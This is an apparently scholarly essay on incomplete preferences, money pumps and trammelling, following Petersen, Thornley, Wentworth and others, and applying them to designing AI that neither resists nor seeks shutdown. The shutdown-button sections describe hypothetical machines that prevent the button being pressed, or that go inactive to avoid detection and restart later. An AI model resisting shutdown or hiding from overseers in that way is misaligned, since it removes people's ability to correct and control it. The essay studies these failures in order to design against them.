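In a part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* written with Eric Chen, Petersen argues that an agent can follow a path that fits only one completion of its preferences without having that completion. The argument uses Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and those the agent actually makes.

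Petersen's example is a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Both are five metres away, in different directions. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will reach the hay. But both directions were permitted and neither was mandatory. We base the prediction on which way the mule set off, and we learn nothing from it about how the mule ranks hay and water.

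The same goes for tree 1. Once the agent has gone on, only one ranking without ties still fits the three results: B−, A, A−. An observer who uses it will correctly predict that the agent will take the diving. But if the observer then resets the agent and presents tree 2, the observer will predict from the same ranking that the agent will take the diving with $50, but the agent may instead go on and take the safari.

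In the discussion of Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that this distinction did not help with his own problem. He wanted to know whether designers could use preferential gaps to build an AI system that would not interfere with its own shutdown, and for that purpose the system's behavior is what matters. As he understood Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent somehow picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences consistent with that plan.

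This describes a resolute agent well, but an agent with a memory rule may settle on a completion much later. In the sweetening pump, trading A for B is compatible with a completion that ranks A+ highest and with one that ranks B highest. An observer can always name a completion at the end of the run, but may not have one to base predictions on before then. Wentworth is still right that a designer has to look at what the agent actually does, and that a range of permitted plans is little comfort if the agent carries out a harmful one.

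Petersen replied to Wentworth that we cannot infer a preference from one choice. An agent offered A, A+ and B will take A+ or B. If it takes B, we cannot conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if it faced the same options again.

Another participant asked for a case in which complete preferences could not represent such an agent. Petersen answered by adding a second choice. Suppose we explain the choice from A, A+ and B by saying that the agent is indifferent between A+ and B. When it then faces A+, B and B+, we must predict that it will take B+, because it prefers B+ to B and so must also prefer B+ to A+. But the agent may take A+. Petersen remarked that anyone can rationalise a past decision in several ways, and that the hard part is predicting the next one. The participant later responded that if complete preferences can always explain a decision afterwards, designers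 might as well build the agent that has them. But an agent built to be indifferent between A+ and B would always take B+ in the second choice, while the agent with gaps may take A+.

Petersen also gives a version in which both choices belong to one tree. The agent first picks A or B+, then picks A+ or B, and keeps both things. It compares bundles item by item, in whichever order gives the best match. It will not end with A and B, because it could have had A+ and B+. The other three bundles are undominated:

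- A and A+
- B+ and A+
- B+ and B

A complete ranking of whole bundles could tie these three, as the extension proof shows. But suppose the observer also assumes that the agent's ranking of bundles comes from a ranking of single items. If the agent ends with each of the three bundles in different runs, the first two bundles require A and B+ to be tied, and the last two require A+ and B to be tied. Then A is tied with B+, which is above B, which is tied with A+, which is above A. No ranking of the items allows this cycle. So repeated runs of a single tree can expose a gap if the observer knows how the agent values items it holds together.

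### Is the policy simply a preference?

After giving up A in the souring pump, an agent with a memory rule always keeps B when it could swap it for A−. One critic of Thornley's policy asked how this differs from acquiring a strict preference for B over A−. If there is no difference, the agent escapes the pump by completing its preferences, at least for that pair, which is what the money-pump argument is meant to show it should do.

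Thornley replied that the answer depends on what we mean by "prefer". If preferring X to Y just means reliably choosing X over Y, then an agent that adopts the policy forms a preference. But we might also require that an agent choosing between lotteries shifts probability from Y to X whenever it can, and the policy does not make it do that.

The two utility functions used earlier for the egg and the album show the difference. One values the album at $99 more than A and the other at $99 less, and both value A− at $1 less. Suppose the agent has given up A and must now choose between two lotteries:

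- L₁ gives B with a probability of 90 per cent and A− otherwise. It is worth $89.00 more than A on one function and $89.20 less on the other.
- L₂ gives B with a probability of 10 per cent and A− otherwise. It is worth $9.00 more than A on one function and $10.80 less on the other.

An expected-utility maximiser that preferred B to A− would take L₁. This agent may take either lottery, because neither is better than the other on both utility functions and neither is worse than A on both.

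The critic suspected that this freedom would expose the agent to a money pump made of lotteries. It does not if A, L₁ and L₂ are the only possible results, because neither A nor L₁ beats L₂ on both functions. But it does if the agent can toss its own weighted coin at node 1, keeping A with a probability of 89 per cent and otherwise trading and taking L₁. That plan is worth $9.79 more than A on one function and $9.81 less on the other, so it beats L₂ on both. An agent that can randomise must therefore include randomised plans in its comparisons, and a policy of checking only the particular options it has turned down is too weak.

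Even if preference is just reliable choice, it is awkward to equate the policy with a preference, because the agent reliably takes the diving over the safari at the end of tree 1 and does the reverse at the end of tree 2. The memory rule already explains both choices. If we said instead that the agent acquires a different preference in each tree and loses it at the reset, we would still need the rule to explain which preference it acquires.

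The preference it supposedly acquires is also narrow. After trading A for B, the agent must refuse A−, but it could still accept A or A+, since it has no preference between B and either of them. Thornley thinks it matters a great deal whether a money pump forces an agent to complete all its preferences in advance or only to settle particular gaps as it meets them.

### Intransitive choices that do no harm

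Economists face a similar question about people who tend to keep what they have. An agent that follows the status quo rule refuses to exchange the plain egg for the album, or the album for the egg with a dollar, but it will exchange the plain egg for the egg with a dollar. If we treat each choice as a preference, the preferences form a circle: the plain egg over the album, the album over the egg with a dollar, and the egg with a dollar over the plain egg.

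But the agent cannot end up with a loss by trading around this circle, because it accepts only strict improvements. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, Mandler (2005) treats intransitive choice of this general kind as compatible with rationality. Mandler adds in the 2025 book that incomplete judgments and intransitive choices need not make an agent worse off, as long as it keeps what it has until someone offers it something unambiguously better.

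The book's *Introduction* applies this to the practice of making people choose and calling the result their preference. Mandler maintains that these "revealed preferences" will violate the classical axioms even when people follow decision rules that never lead to dominated outcomes. People's underlying judgments can remain transitive while the observer's record of their choices forms a cycle, because a person who keeps the status quo may not consider it better than the alternative.

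The status quo rule fails the sweetening pump, so an agent that follows it is "never dominated" only in the sense that it never ends with something worse than it started with. A memory rule combined with a check on the results still available supports Mandler's claim better. In the two trees, an agent that uses both makes choices that no complete and transitive ranking fits, but it never misses a result that it strictly prefers to the one it gets.

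Another possible explanation of status quo choices is that preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person with different possessions as distinct agents. Many claims about preferences then become untestable, and nobody can say whether the person's decisions leave them better or worse off. Unchanging but incomplete preferences avoid both problems.

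The objection also applies to the two trees. If we let the agent's preference between the holidays depend on which tree it is in, we could explain any final choice, even taking the bare safari after refusing the safari with $50. If we instead explain its behavior by fixed incomplete preferences and a memory rule, that choice is impossible, so seeing the agent make it would show that our explanation was wrong.

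## Do long histories complete an agent's behaviour?

The two-tree test needs a reset, so that the agent makes its second choice without remembering the first. Suppose instead that the agent is never reset and keeps receiving offers for years, remembering what it has turned down. Each option it turns down may rule out something later, so it might gradually lose its freedom to choose either way, until it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this the Trammelling Concern. Trammelling occurs when repeated choices shrink the set of options between which the agent may still choose either way.

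In the discussion of that article, one participant asked Petersen whether each choice in his examples replaces the result of the previous choice or adds to it. Long histories affect an agent's behaviour very differently in the two cases.

### Choices that replace one another

When an agent trades one thing for another, only what it holds at the end counts. Suppose an agent cannot compare an egg with an album, whatever money comes with each, and each comes with a whole number of dollars from zero to ten. Once the agent has turned down both the egg with $10 and the album with $10, its memory rule excludes the other twenty prospects. But it may still swap those two for each other, however many times it has already done so, because neither is worse than the other.

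Petersen and Eric Chen make the same point about any agent that cannot compare A with B. If it takes A today, it may still take B tomorrow. When we add tomorrow's choice to the decision tree, every path still ends in A or B, and neither is dominated. Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's memory rule, restricts which outcomes the agent may end with but does not otherwise limit how it reaches them.

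### Choices whose results add up

Now suppose the agent keeps everything it chooses. For example, a conservation trust buys land and cannot compare wetland with woodland. It considers one total better than another only if the first has at least as much of both and more of one. We write a total as a pair, with hectares of wetland first, so (2,0) is two hectares of wetland and no woodland.

The trust knows it will make two purchases. For the first it can have (2,0) or (0,1), and for the second (1,0) or (0,2), all at the same price. It has a preferential gap between the options in each case, so it could choose either one if that were its only purchase. Together, the two purchases have four possible totals.

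| First purchase | Second purchase | Total | Weights on wetland that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | (1,0) | (3,0) | Above 2/3 |
| (2,0) | (0,2) | (2,2) | Between 1/3 and 2/3 |
| (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) | None |
| (0,1) | (0,2) | (0,3) | Below 1/3 |

The total (2,2) dominates (1,1), so if the trust buys woodland first, it must buy woodland again, although it has no preference between the two plots in the second purchase. If it buys wetland first, it may still choose either.

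The weights in the last column describe a buyer with complete preferences, who values each hectare of wetland at w and each hectare of woodland at 1 − w, with w between 0 and 1. This buyer values (3,0) at 3w, (2,2) at 2, (1,1) at 1 and (0,3) at 3(1 − w). So (3,0) beats (2,2) when w is above 2/3, and (0,3) beats it when w is below 1/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two totals tie for best. For each of the trust's undominated totals, some such buyer would have chosen it.

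Petersen's example has the same structure. An agent picks A or B+, then A+ or B, and keeps both items. Either option is permissible each time, but the two picks can combine into a result that is worse in every respect than another the agent could have had.

### From many purchases to an exchange rate

With more purchases, an observer can narrow down the weights much further. Suppose there are 99 purchases, numbered 1 to 99, and in purchase k the trust can buy either 100 − k hectares of wetland or k hectares of woodland. (Replacing 100 with 3 gives the two purchases above.) A buyer with weight w chooses wetland in purchase k if w(100 − k) is greater than (1 − w)k, that is, if w is greater than k/100.

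If the trust buys woodland in purchase i and wetland in a later purchase j, it gets i hectares of woodland and 100 − j of wetland. The reverse would give it j hectares of woodland and 100 − i of wetland, which is more of both. So once the trust has bought woodland, it must buy woodland every time after that. Only 100 of the 2⁹⁹ possible plans are undominated, and each matches a range of weights one percentage point wide.

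Suppose the trust buys wetland in the first 40 of its 99 purchases and woodland in the rest. All its choices fit any w between 0.40 and 0.41. A hectare of wetland is worth w/(1 − w) hectares of woodland to a buyer with weight w, so the trust appears to value a hectare of wetland at between 0.67 and 0.69 hectares of woodland.

The same offers could settle the rate much sooner in a different order. Purchase 50 could come first, followed by purchase 75 if the trust bought wetland or purchase 25 if it bought woodland. Each of these offers falls in the middle of the remaining range, so the trust is free to choose either, and its choice roughly halves the range. At most seven such purchases determine all the others.

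Even then, the trust's behaviour is incomplete. If the series also included a choice between 119 hectares of wetland and 81 of woodland, the dividing weight would be 81/200, or 0.405, which lies inside the remaining range, so the trust could still choose either.

The trust's apparent exchange rate lasts only as long as its memory, because nothing in its preferences fixes the rate. If it forgot its purchases and faced the series again, it could settle on a completely different rate. In the two-purchase series, for instance, it might end with (3,0) the first time and (0,3) after forgetting, for a total of (3,3). Ending with (2,2) both times would have given it (4,4). A trust that remembered the first series and knew all four purchases in advance would rule out (3,3).

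### Totals that no weights select

The match between undominated totals and weights depends on the offers. Suppose the first purchase is now between (3,0) and (0,3), while the second is still between (1,0) and (0,2). The possible totals are (4,0), (3,2), (1,3) and (0,5), none of which is dominated. But no weights make (1,3) the best total. It is worth 3 − 2w, while (3,2) is worth 2 + w and (0,5) is worth 5 − 5w. It is therefore at least as good as (3,2) only if w is at most 1/3, and at least as good as (0,5) only if w is at least 2/3.

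A complete ranking can still put any undominated result of a single run first, including (1,3). A buyer who wants three hectares of woodland around every hectare of wetland, and has little use for a surplus of either, might rank the totals this way. This buyer has complete preferences but no fixed exchange rate between woodland and wetland.

To rule out (1,3), we need two further assumptions:

- The trust can choose a lottery over plans, for example by tossing a coin, and includes such lotteries in its comparisons.
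- It compares lotteries by the expected number of hectares of each kind of land.

The trust could then toss a fair coin to decide its first purchase, and buy woodland for its second. This gives it an even chance of (3,2) or (0,5), so its expected total is (1.5, 3.5), which is better than (1,3) in both respects.

Under these assumptions, a plan in a finite, known series is undominated exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of expected wetland and woodland, for some pair of positive weights. We can see why by plotting each plan's expected totals on a graph, with wetland on one axis and woodland on the other. Lotteries fill in the space between the plans, giving a shape with straight edges and no dents. Through any undominated point, we can draw a downward-sloping line with the whole shape on or below it, and the line's slope gives the relative weights.

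The trust might reasonably reject the second assumption. If it mainly wants to avoid having no wetland, it may prefer getting (1,3) for sure to a coin toss that could leave it with (0,5).

A long history can have some of the same effect as a coin toss. Suppose the trust goes through the new pair of purchases twice and ends with (1,3) each time, for a total of (2,6). It could have taken (3,2) once and (0,5) once, for a total of (3,7), which is higher on both counts. The choices that no weights could explain are now dominated. More generally, the Shapley–Folkman lemma, a result about adding up sets, implies that an undominated total can fall short of what lotteries would offer by at most the size of a few purchases, however long the series. In a long enough series, this shortfall is small compared with the total.

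### What Petersen proves about trammelling

The trust knew every purchase in advance. For agents that know the whole tree, or can at least assign probabilities to what they don't know, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* argues informally that trammelling does not occur, because the agent chooses among whole plans and any later restriction was already part of the plan it chose. The paper's formal results concern agents that are unaware of some of their future choices. Such an agent treats an outcome as final, giving no weight to the possibility that it leads to another choice, and discovers when it gets there that it must choose again.

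According to Proposition 7, such discoveries do not trammel an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality in a tree without chance events if they reveal no new prospects. Suppose the agent can take A or B, and finds after taking B that it can still have either. Neither was dominated by any prospect it knew about, so neither is dominated now, and the agent is free to choose either.

New prospects can restrict an agent's choices. If an agent in the souring pump learns of A− only after trading A for B, its memory rule makes it keep B, even though its preferences alone would also allow it to choose A−. An agent that knew the whole tree would have ruled out A− from the start, but this one could not, because it had never considered A−.

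To cover such cases, Petersen extends the rule so that the agent never picks something if it knew earlier that it could have had something better. He then proves limits on how much this extended rule can restrict an agent with transitive preferences in trees without chance events:

- **Proposition 8.** However the tree grows, the agent may choose either way between available prospects that it cannot compare with one another, provided that it strictly prefers no prospect at all to any of them.
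- **Proposition 9.** Suppose the prospects fall into comparability classes, so that the agent can compare any two prospects in the same class and no two from different classes. Then there are at least as many prospects between which its choice is guaranteed to stay free as there are classes.

Corollary 2 gives a second bound under the same assumptions as Proposition 9. The article concludes that completion can never exceed a limit set by the number of mutually incomparable options.

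The guarantee covers only the best prospects in each class. The eggs and albums with up to $10 form two classes of eleven prospects each. The agent always remains free to choose between the egg with $10 and the album with $10, however long its history, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other twenty prospects. For example, an agent that has turned down the egg with $7 must take the album with $5 over the egg with $6.

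### When the prospects do not fall into classes

Proposition 9 also requires comparability to be transitive. If the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it must be able to compare X with Z. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* notes that many agents with transitive preferences do not meet this condition.

Proposition 9 does not apply to the original owner of the egg, because her prospects cannot be sorted into separate classes. She can compare the album with the egg plus a million dollars, and the egg plus a million dollars with the plain egg, but not the album with the plain egg. The same happens whenever a large enough sweetening of one of two incomparable options makes them comparable.

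The trust's four final totals happen to form three classes, because the only two it can compare are (2,2) and (1,1). But if the trust thinks its first purchase will be its last, (2,0) is also a prospect. It can compare (2,0) with both (3,0) and (2,2), but it cannot compare those two with each other. So the prospects don't divide into such classes in the kind of case the proposition is about.

Proposition 8 still holds, since it requires only transitive preferences, but it may guarantee very little. If the egg with a million dollars is among the possible prospects and the owner prefers it to all the others, the proposition doesn't apply to any pair. She may go on choosing freely for years if nobody offers her the million dollars, but the proposition doesn't guarantee that she will.

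Accumulating choices raise a further difficulty if the trust does not know what it will be offered later. Suppose it buys (0,1), believing that this is its only purchase, and is then offered (1,0) or (0,2). Petersen's extended rule lets it buy the wetland and end with (1,1), because the (2,0) it turned down is not better than (1,1), and it did not know then that (2,0) could lead to (2,2). The trust ends up with less of both kinds of land than it could have had.

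The trust might prevent this by working out, after each new offer, which totals it could have reached by now. Petersen deliberately excludes from his rule what would have followed from the options the agent passed up, because including this would sometimes leave the rule undefined. For example, suppose the trust that reached (1,3) now gets an unexpected third offer of (2,0) or (0,2). It can end with (3,3) or (1,5), but with different earlier purchases it could have had (3,4), which beats (3,3), or (2,5), which beats (1,5). Both remaining options are dominated in hindsight, so a rule that excluded them would leave the trust nothing to choose.

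A trust that used the same weights from the start would never face this problem, because its total after each purchase would be the best available by those weights. For long histories of unforeseen purchases to look like the result of a fixed exchange rate, the trust has to keep to one, which Petersen's rule does not require.

### Wentworth's objection

Wentworth thought the argument about known trees proved the wrong thing. He took the rule to mean that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences. We may not know in advance which complete preferences these will be, but he did not see why that meant there was no trammelling. He wrote that the proposal "frontloads all the trammelling", so that it all happens at the first step.

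He supported this with a comparison. Someone could admit that an agent's preferences would become complete over time, but deny that this was trammelling because nobody could predict how they would be completed. That person would only be redefining "trammelling" and ignoring the original problem.

Petersen replied that no trammelling, as he defines it, has been moved to the start, because the agent still picks its plan from as large a set as before.

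Both descriptions fit the trust with 99 purchases. Before it buys anything, it can reach any of 100 totals, and it has no preference among them. But an observer who arrives after the trust's first woodland purchase will see it buy woodland every time.

But the trust need not settle its rate at the first step. If the offers come in the order that halves the range, it still has a free choice at each of the first few purchases.

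### The shutdown button

Wentworth wanted a machine that would not spend resources to get its shutdown button pressed or to prevent this. It should still work towards better results both when the button is pressed and when it is not.

He argued that such behaviour would have to reveal a preferential gap. Suppose the machine produces something useful, and changing the state of the button uses up one unit of output. If the button is not pressed, the machine may produce 10 units or 15, and it prefers 15. It refuses to give up one unit to move from the unpressed outcome with 10 units to a particular pressed outcome, or from that pressed outcome to the unpressed outcome with 15.

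Now suppose the machine has complete preferences. It values each unpressed outcome at its output, values the pressed outcome at p, and subtracts one for the payment. The first refusal means that p − 1 is at most 10, so p is at most 11. The second means that 15 − 1 is at most p, so p is at least 14. No value of p satisfies both. Wentworth therefore asked whether trammelling would remove the gap from the machine's behaviour, even if the gap remained in the preferences its designers gave it.

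A gap in the machine's preferences is not enough to produce the behaviour he wanted. If the machine has no preference between the pressed outcome less one unit and an unpressed outcome, it may or may not pay to have the button pressed. A memory rule would stop it from paying to have the button pressed and then paying again to undo this, because it could have had the same result for nothing. But the rule would not stop it from making just one of these payments.

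Petersen agreed that permitting several outcomes is not enough. Thornley's proposal for machines that allow shutdown has further requirements, including an important principle called Timestep Near-Dominance. Roughly, it requires that the machine does not mind shifting probability between courses of events that differ in when it shuts down. A machine with complete preferences would strictly prefer some of these to others, and would have a reason to interfere with the button. Petersen cares about which options are permitted at the start because this shows which options the machine does not mind shifting probability between.

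This works for two options with a gap between them, since a shift in probability that is better on one utility function is worse on another. With three or more, an agent may have preferences about some shifts even when it is permitted to choose any of the options. The agent in the earlier example could choose A, B or C, but strictly preferred a coin toss between A and B to C. The list of permitted options therefore doesn't determine an agent's attitude to shifts in probability, which needs a separate requirement.

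Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both his memory rule and all of Thornley's requirements, but he thought his results gave reason for optimism. If the agent can compare two outcomes only when it shuts down at the same time in both, then outcomes with the same shutdown time form a comparability class, and the agent remains free to choose between the best outcomes of each class. It would then meet, by design, the condition that the egg's owner failed to meet.

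The restriction to the best outcomes still matters. Suppose the machine turns down an unpressed outcome with 15 units and allows the button to be pressed, then unexpectedly gets a chance to return to an unpressed outcome with 10. If both unpressed outcomes have the same shutdown time, its memory rule requires it to refuse. It would then reliably choose one state of the button over the other, which is what Wentworth wanted to avoid.

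### A detour through the other state

Another participant in the discussion offered a counterexample based on the sweetening pump. Let A be an outcome in which the button is not pressed, B one in which it is pressed, and A+ an outcome better than A in which it is not pressed. If the machine foresees that it can exchange B for A+, it must take B first to get A+. So it reliably chooses B over A at the first step, although it cannot compare them, and it does so by acting on the button. The participant imagined a machine that arranges to start up again when conditions are better, then becomes inactive to avoid detection.

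Petersen replied that the machine may end with either A+ or B, so it has no reason to shift probability from one towards the other. The participant answered that the first step was still forced. Both claims are true, because Petersen's is about the final result and the participant's is about how the machine gets there.

The counterexample is weaker if the machine's preferences concern whole courses of events. A designer could then also leave a gap in its preferences between staying on throughout and shutting down for a while before producing more. The machine would no longer prefer A+ to A, and nothing in the tree would require it to take the first step. Petersen himself wanted to omit the shutdown button from such examples, because they leave out some requirements of Thornley's full proposal.

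The participant also suggested that a machine might use its starting state to choose between outcomes it cannot compare. If it started with the button unpressed, it would aim for the best outcome it could foresee in which the button stayed unpressed, and might prevent anyone from pressing it.

### Bargains without bargainers

Wentworth also pictured the machine as two subagents, one concerned with outcomes where the button is pressed and the other with outcomes where it is not. He worried that they would trade with each other. The machine might then try to get the button pressed when this was especially valuable to the first subagent, and to keep it unpressed when that was especially valuable to the second.

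Such a bargain could arise over the trust's purchases if one member of its board cared only about wetland and another only about woodland. They could agree to buy wetland first and woodland second. Each would then get two hectares of what they wanted, instead of the one they would get if the trust bought in the reverse order.

Petersen objected that his results do not depend on subagents, and that a group of subagents is not the same as one agent with incomplete preferences, though he thought collusion would be the main initial obstacle to building such an agent out of subagents. He asked for an example of a commitment that the agent itself would strictly prefer to what it already does under his rule. No such commitment exists for a trust that knows both purchases, because the rule already excludes (1,1).

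But the participant who had raised the counterexample thought this missed the point. The agent cannot improve on its choices because it already chooses as the bargaining subagents would. The trust can rule out (1,1) without board members, and the same reasoning leaves it only plans that fit a fixed exchange rate in the series of 99 purchases. Petersen is right that the trust need not divide the gains in any particular way, since it may also end with (3,0) or (0,3). If a machine's choices about its button added up in the same way over many occasions, it could also come to trade off one state of the button against the other at a fixed rate.

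### How many choices would it take?

In the earlier discussion of the Caprice Rule, someone suggested to Thornley that an agent following the rule would complete its preferences over time, because each choice between options it couldn't rank would add a new preference. Thornley agreed, but said the agent's preferences would become complete only after it had been able to choose from a wide enough array of options. He said this might take a very long time or never happen, depending on details he was still working out.

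The number of choices alone does not determine how long it takes for an agent's behaviour to become complete. The agent with the egg and the album can keep swapping them at $10 each indefinitely without completing that part of its preferences. But if the trust knows all 99 purchases and they come in the right order, at most its first seven choices will determine the rest.

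## Uncertain offers and the incentive to complete one's preferences

An agent with gaps in its preferences can behave for years as if they were complete. It might also close the gaps deliberately, by changing its preferences or by committing in advance to choose one way. It would have a reason to close them if doing so led to results it already prefers to those it would otherwise get. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that capable agents would have such a reason.

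### A bargain between traders

Soares's argument came out of a debate with Wentworth about markets. Wentworth held that a market can be impossible to exploit and still pass up certain gains. Suppose Alice and Bob are the only traders, and an outsider makes them two offers. In the first, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob receives two mushrooms. In the second, Alice receives three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first because she would lose a pepper, and Bob vetoes the second because he would lose mushrooms, so the market refuses both. Soares replied that traders who really wanted the goods would accept both offers, and Alice would then give Bob a pepper. Each would end up with one more pepper and the same number of mushrooms.

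Alice and Bob can gain by agreeing beforehand even if they cannot pay each other. Suppose they will receive one of two equally likely offers. In one, Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, and in the other, the reverse happens. If each vetoes the offer that would cost them a dollar, neither gets anything. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each has an even chance of gaining a million dollars or losing one dollar.

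The argument persuaded Wentworth, and *Why Not Subagents?* develops it into a general claim about incomplete preferences. John and David, who change their pizza only if both agree, can stay stuck with mushroom although both prefer pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on exchanging mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on exchanging anchovy for pepperoni. As a pair they would then rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, which makes their joint preferences over the three pizzas complete.

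David might be worse off under this contract. He likes anchovy best, and if people offer pepperoni for anchovy much more often than anchovy for mushroom, the contract will mostly replace his anchovy with pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a lottery decide, when the contract is signed, whether each man gives up his veto. They set the probabilities so that the pair is exactly as likely to end with anchovy as without the contract. The only change is that pepperoni becomes more likely and mushroom less likely, and both men prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

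Suitable probabilities exist because the chance of anchovy changes continuously with each man's probability of giving up his veto, rising with John's and falling with David's. If anchovy is more likely when both men are certain to give up their vetoes than it was without a contract, lowering John's probability far enough returns the chance of anchovy to its old value. If anchovy is less likely, lowering David's probability does the same.

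Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences with gaps of this sort are unstable, because some contract always improves on them. Once no such gaps remain, lack of preference is transitive, so the agent can sort the options into groups ranked from best to worst, and a utility function can represent the ranking. This ranking covers only sure options. To rank lotteries by expected utility, the agent would also have to satisfy independence and continuity, which the contract does not ensure.

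### The contract in the sweetening pump

The same contract works for a single agent in the sweetening pump, where the agent can keep A or trade it for B, and can then keep B or trade it for A+. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to decide at each node. It could instead commit to always trading A for B and then trading B for A+ with a probability of three quarters.

| How the agent chooses | A | B | A+ |
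|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at both nodes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Always leaves A, then takes A+ with probability 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Always leaves A, then tosses a coin | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The commitment to three quarters moves a probability of one half from A to A+ and doesn't change the probability of B. A+ is worth a dollar more than A on both utility functions for the egg and the album, so the expected value rises by 50 cents on each. If the agent commits only to leaving A and still tosses a coin at node 2, B also becomes more likely. On the function where the album is worth $99 less than A, this lowers the expected value from −$24.50 to −$49.00, so the agent doesn't prefer it to making no commitment.

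The agent can carry out the useful commitment by drawing a ranking at random. With probability three quarters it adopts the ranking A+, B, A, and otherwise B, A+, A. Both rankings complete its preferences, and a myopic agent that follows either one will leave A. Gillen suggested that one could turn this into a new money pump by charging the agent a small fee for the chance to complete its preferences. The coin-tossing agent should pay up to 50 cents.

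An agent that follows the Caprice Rule should pay nothing for a contract. It always ends this pump with B or A+, never A, so a contract could only move probability between B and A+. Any such change makes the agent worse off on one of its two functions. Gillen withdrew his suggestion when he realised that the rule never lets the agent keep A in this pump, and he concluded that it would be pointless for such an agent to modify itself.

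So the gain comes from correcting a bad way of choosing, which the agent can do without ranking B against anything. Myopic agents with complete preferences can gain from commitments too. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and A to A−, and can trade A for A− and then A− for A+. If it considers only the trade in front of it, it will refuse the first trade and miss A+. Thornley took this as a sign that the argument is more about the value of commitments to myopic agents than about incompleteness.

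### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley put a dilemma to Wentworth and Lorell. If an agent foresees the offers, it can follow the Caprice Rule and has no need to complete its preferences. If it doesn't foresee them, it may keep A and miss A+, but it won't know that A+ was available, so nothing prompts it to change its preferences. Thornley also doubts that we should call this a dominated strategy, because in the same sense he would be following one whenever he failed to buy a lottery ticket that happened to win.

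One participant in the discussion objected that this reasoning would also excuse circular preferences. An agent that considers only the current trade gets what it prefers in every trade, and may not care that it is losing money. The pressure to change comes from outside the agent, from whatever process selected or trained it and penalised its losses. Thornley had allowed that a far-sighted designer could give a myopic agent complete preferences, and that the usual way of training AI systems, which adjusts them in small steps towards a better score, might make that hard to avoid, but this would not show that a capable agent arrives at complete preferences by itself. The participant also found it odd to imagine a process that trains an agent hard against dominated strategies but leaves it short-sighted, since looking ahead is a good way to avoid them.

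Thornley added that even a far-sighted designer may have nothing to gain by settling the agent's choice between A and B. Suppose the agent will be myopic, and will face one of two pumps with equal probability:

- **The A+ pump.** It can take A, or go on and choose between B and A+.
- **The B+ pump.** It can take B, or go on and choose between A and B+.

When it compares A with B at the start, the agent favours A with probability p. It misses a better option if it favours A in the A+ pump or B in the B+ pump, and the chance of this is

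½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Committing the agent to A or to B changes only p, so the chance of a miss stays at one half. If the A+ pump had a probability of 0.6, committing the agent to B would lower that chance to 0.4. To lower it further, the designer would have to make the agent look ahead, and the agent could then follow the Caprice Rule.

The arithmetic is right, but the chance of a miss is a poor measure of what the designer can achieve. Suppose the designer picks one of two rankings with equal probability, either (A+, B+, A, B) or (A+, B+, B, A). The agent still misses a better option half the time, but when it goes on, it now always takes the improved option. The table gives the chance of each final result over both pumps, again assuming the improved versions are worth a dollar more.

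| How the agent chooses | A | A+ | B | B+ | Gain over coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopically, with a coin toss at every node | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | None |
| Myopically, by a ranking drawn at random | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | $0.25 |
| With foresight, always going on to the improved option | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | $0.75 |

The gains are the same on both utility functions, so Wentworth and Lorell are right that a random completion helps the myopic agent, even here. Thornley is right that foresight helps it more, and the agent in the last row gets its 75 cents without deciding whether A is better than B.

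### Trades that may never come

Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. When somebody offers John and David anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they cannot tell whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni. Wentworth thought that rules like Caprice mostly rely on differences between small decision trees and the real world.

Thornley replied by adding chance to the decision tree. Suppose that after trading A for B, the agent has only a 50% chance of being offered A+, and that it expects to accept the offer with probability p. Trading is then a lottery that gives A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. As in the earlier calculation for this pump, the agent would strictly prefer the lottery to A only if the chance of A+ were above 0.99. Here that chance is at most 0.5, so the agent may keep A.

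This changes the conclusion about the contract, because an agent that follows the Caprice Rule may now end with A. It can keep A, trade and keep B whatever happens, or trade and take A+ if the offer comes. None of these plans is worse than another on both functions, so the rule allows the agent to choose any of them, or pick one at random. If it tosses a coin between keeping A and keeping B, it has an even chance of each. Planning to take A+ if offered would instead have given it an even chance of A+ and B, which is worth 50 cents more on both functions. Someone could sell the agent this improvement through a contract.

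An agent can avoid this by comparing random plans along with the others and rejecting the coin toss between A and B before it picks. It then again gains nothing from the contract. To do this, the agent needs an estimate of how likely each offer is. If the estimate is wrong, Thornley says, the dilemma returns, because an agent that has overlooked an opportunity won't change its preferences because of it.

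The contract depends on such estimates too. *Why Not Subagents?* notes that John and David may find no probabilities that suit them both if they expect different offers. They might then bet with each other instead. The paper also allows that the value of holding mushroom changes as they learn how many vegetarians are around, so they may have to commit to a policy that responds to new information rather than to a fixed ranking. Such a policy is hard to distinguish from what an agent with gaps in its preferences and a good choice rule already has.

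Wentworth pointed out that in every one of Thornley's cases, the agent loses nothing by leaving its preferences incomplete, but never does better by doing so. If a trade has no chance of coming up, for example, adding a preference about it makes no difference, so the agent is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them alone. He expected such ties to be much rarer in a world with many opportunities to trade. They would be rarer for an agent that chooses badly. But an agent that compares all its plans, including random ones, already follows the best plan it can by its own preferences, and more opportunities to trade do not change that.

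### Is A worse than an even chance of A+ or B?

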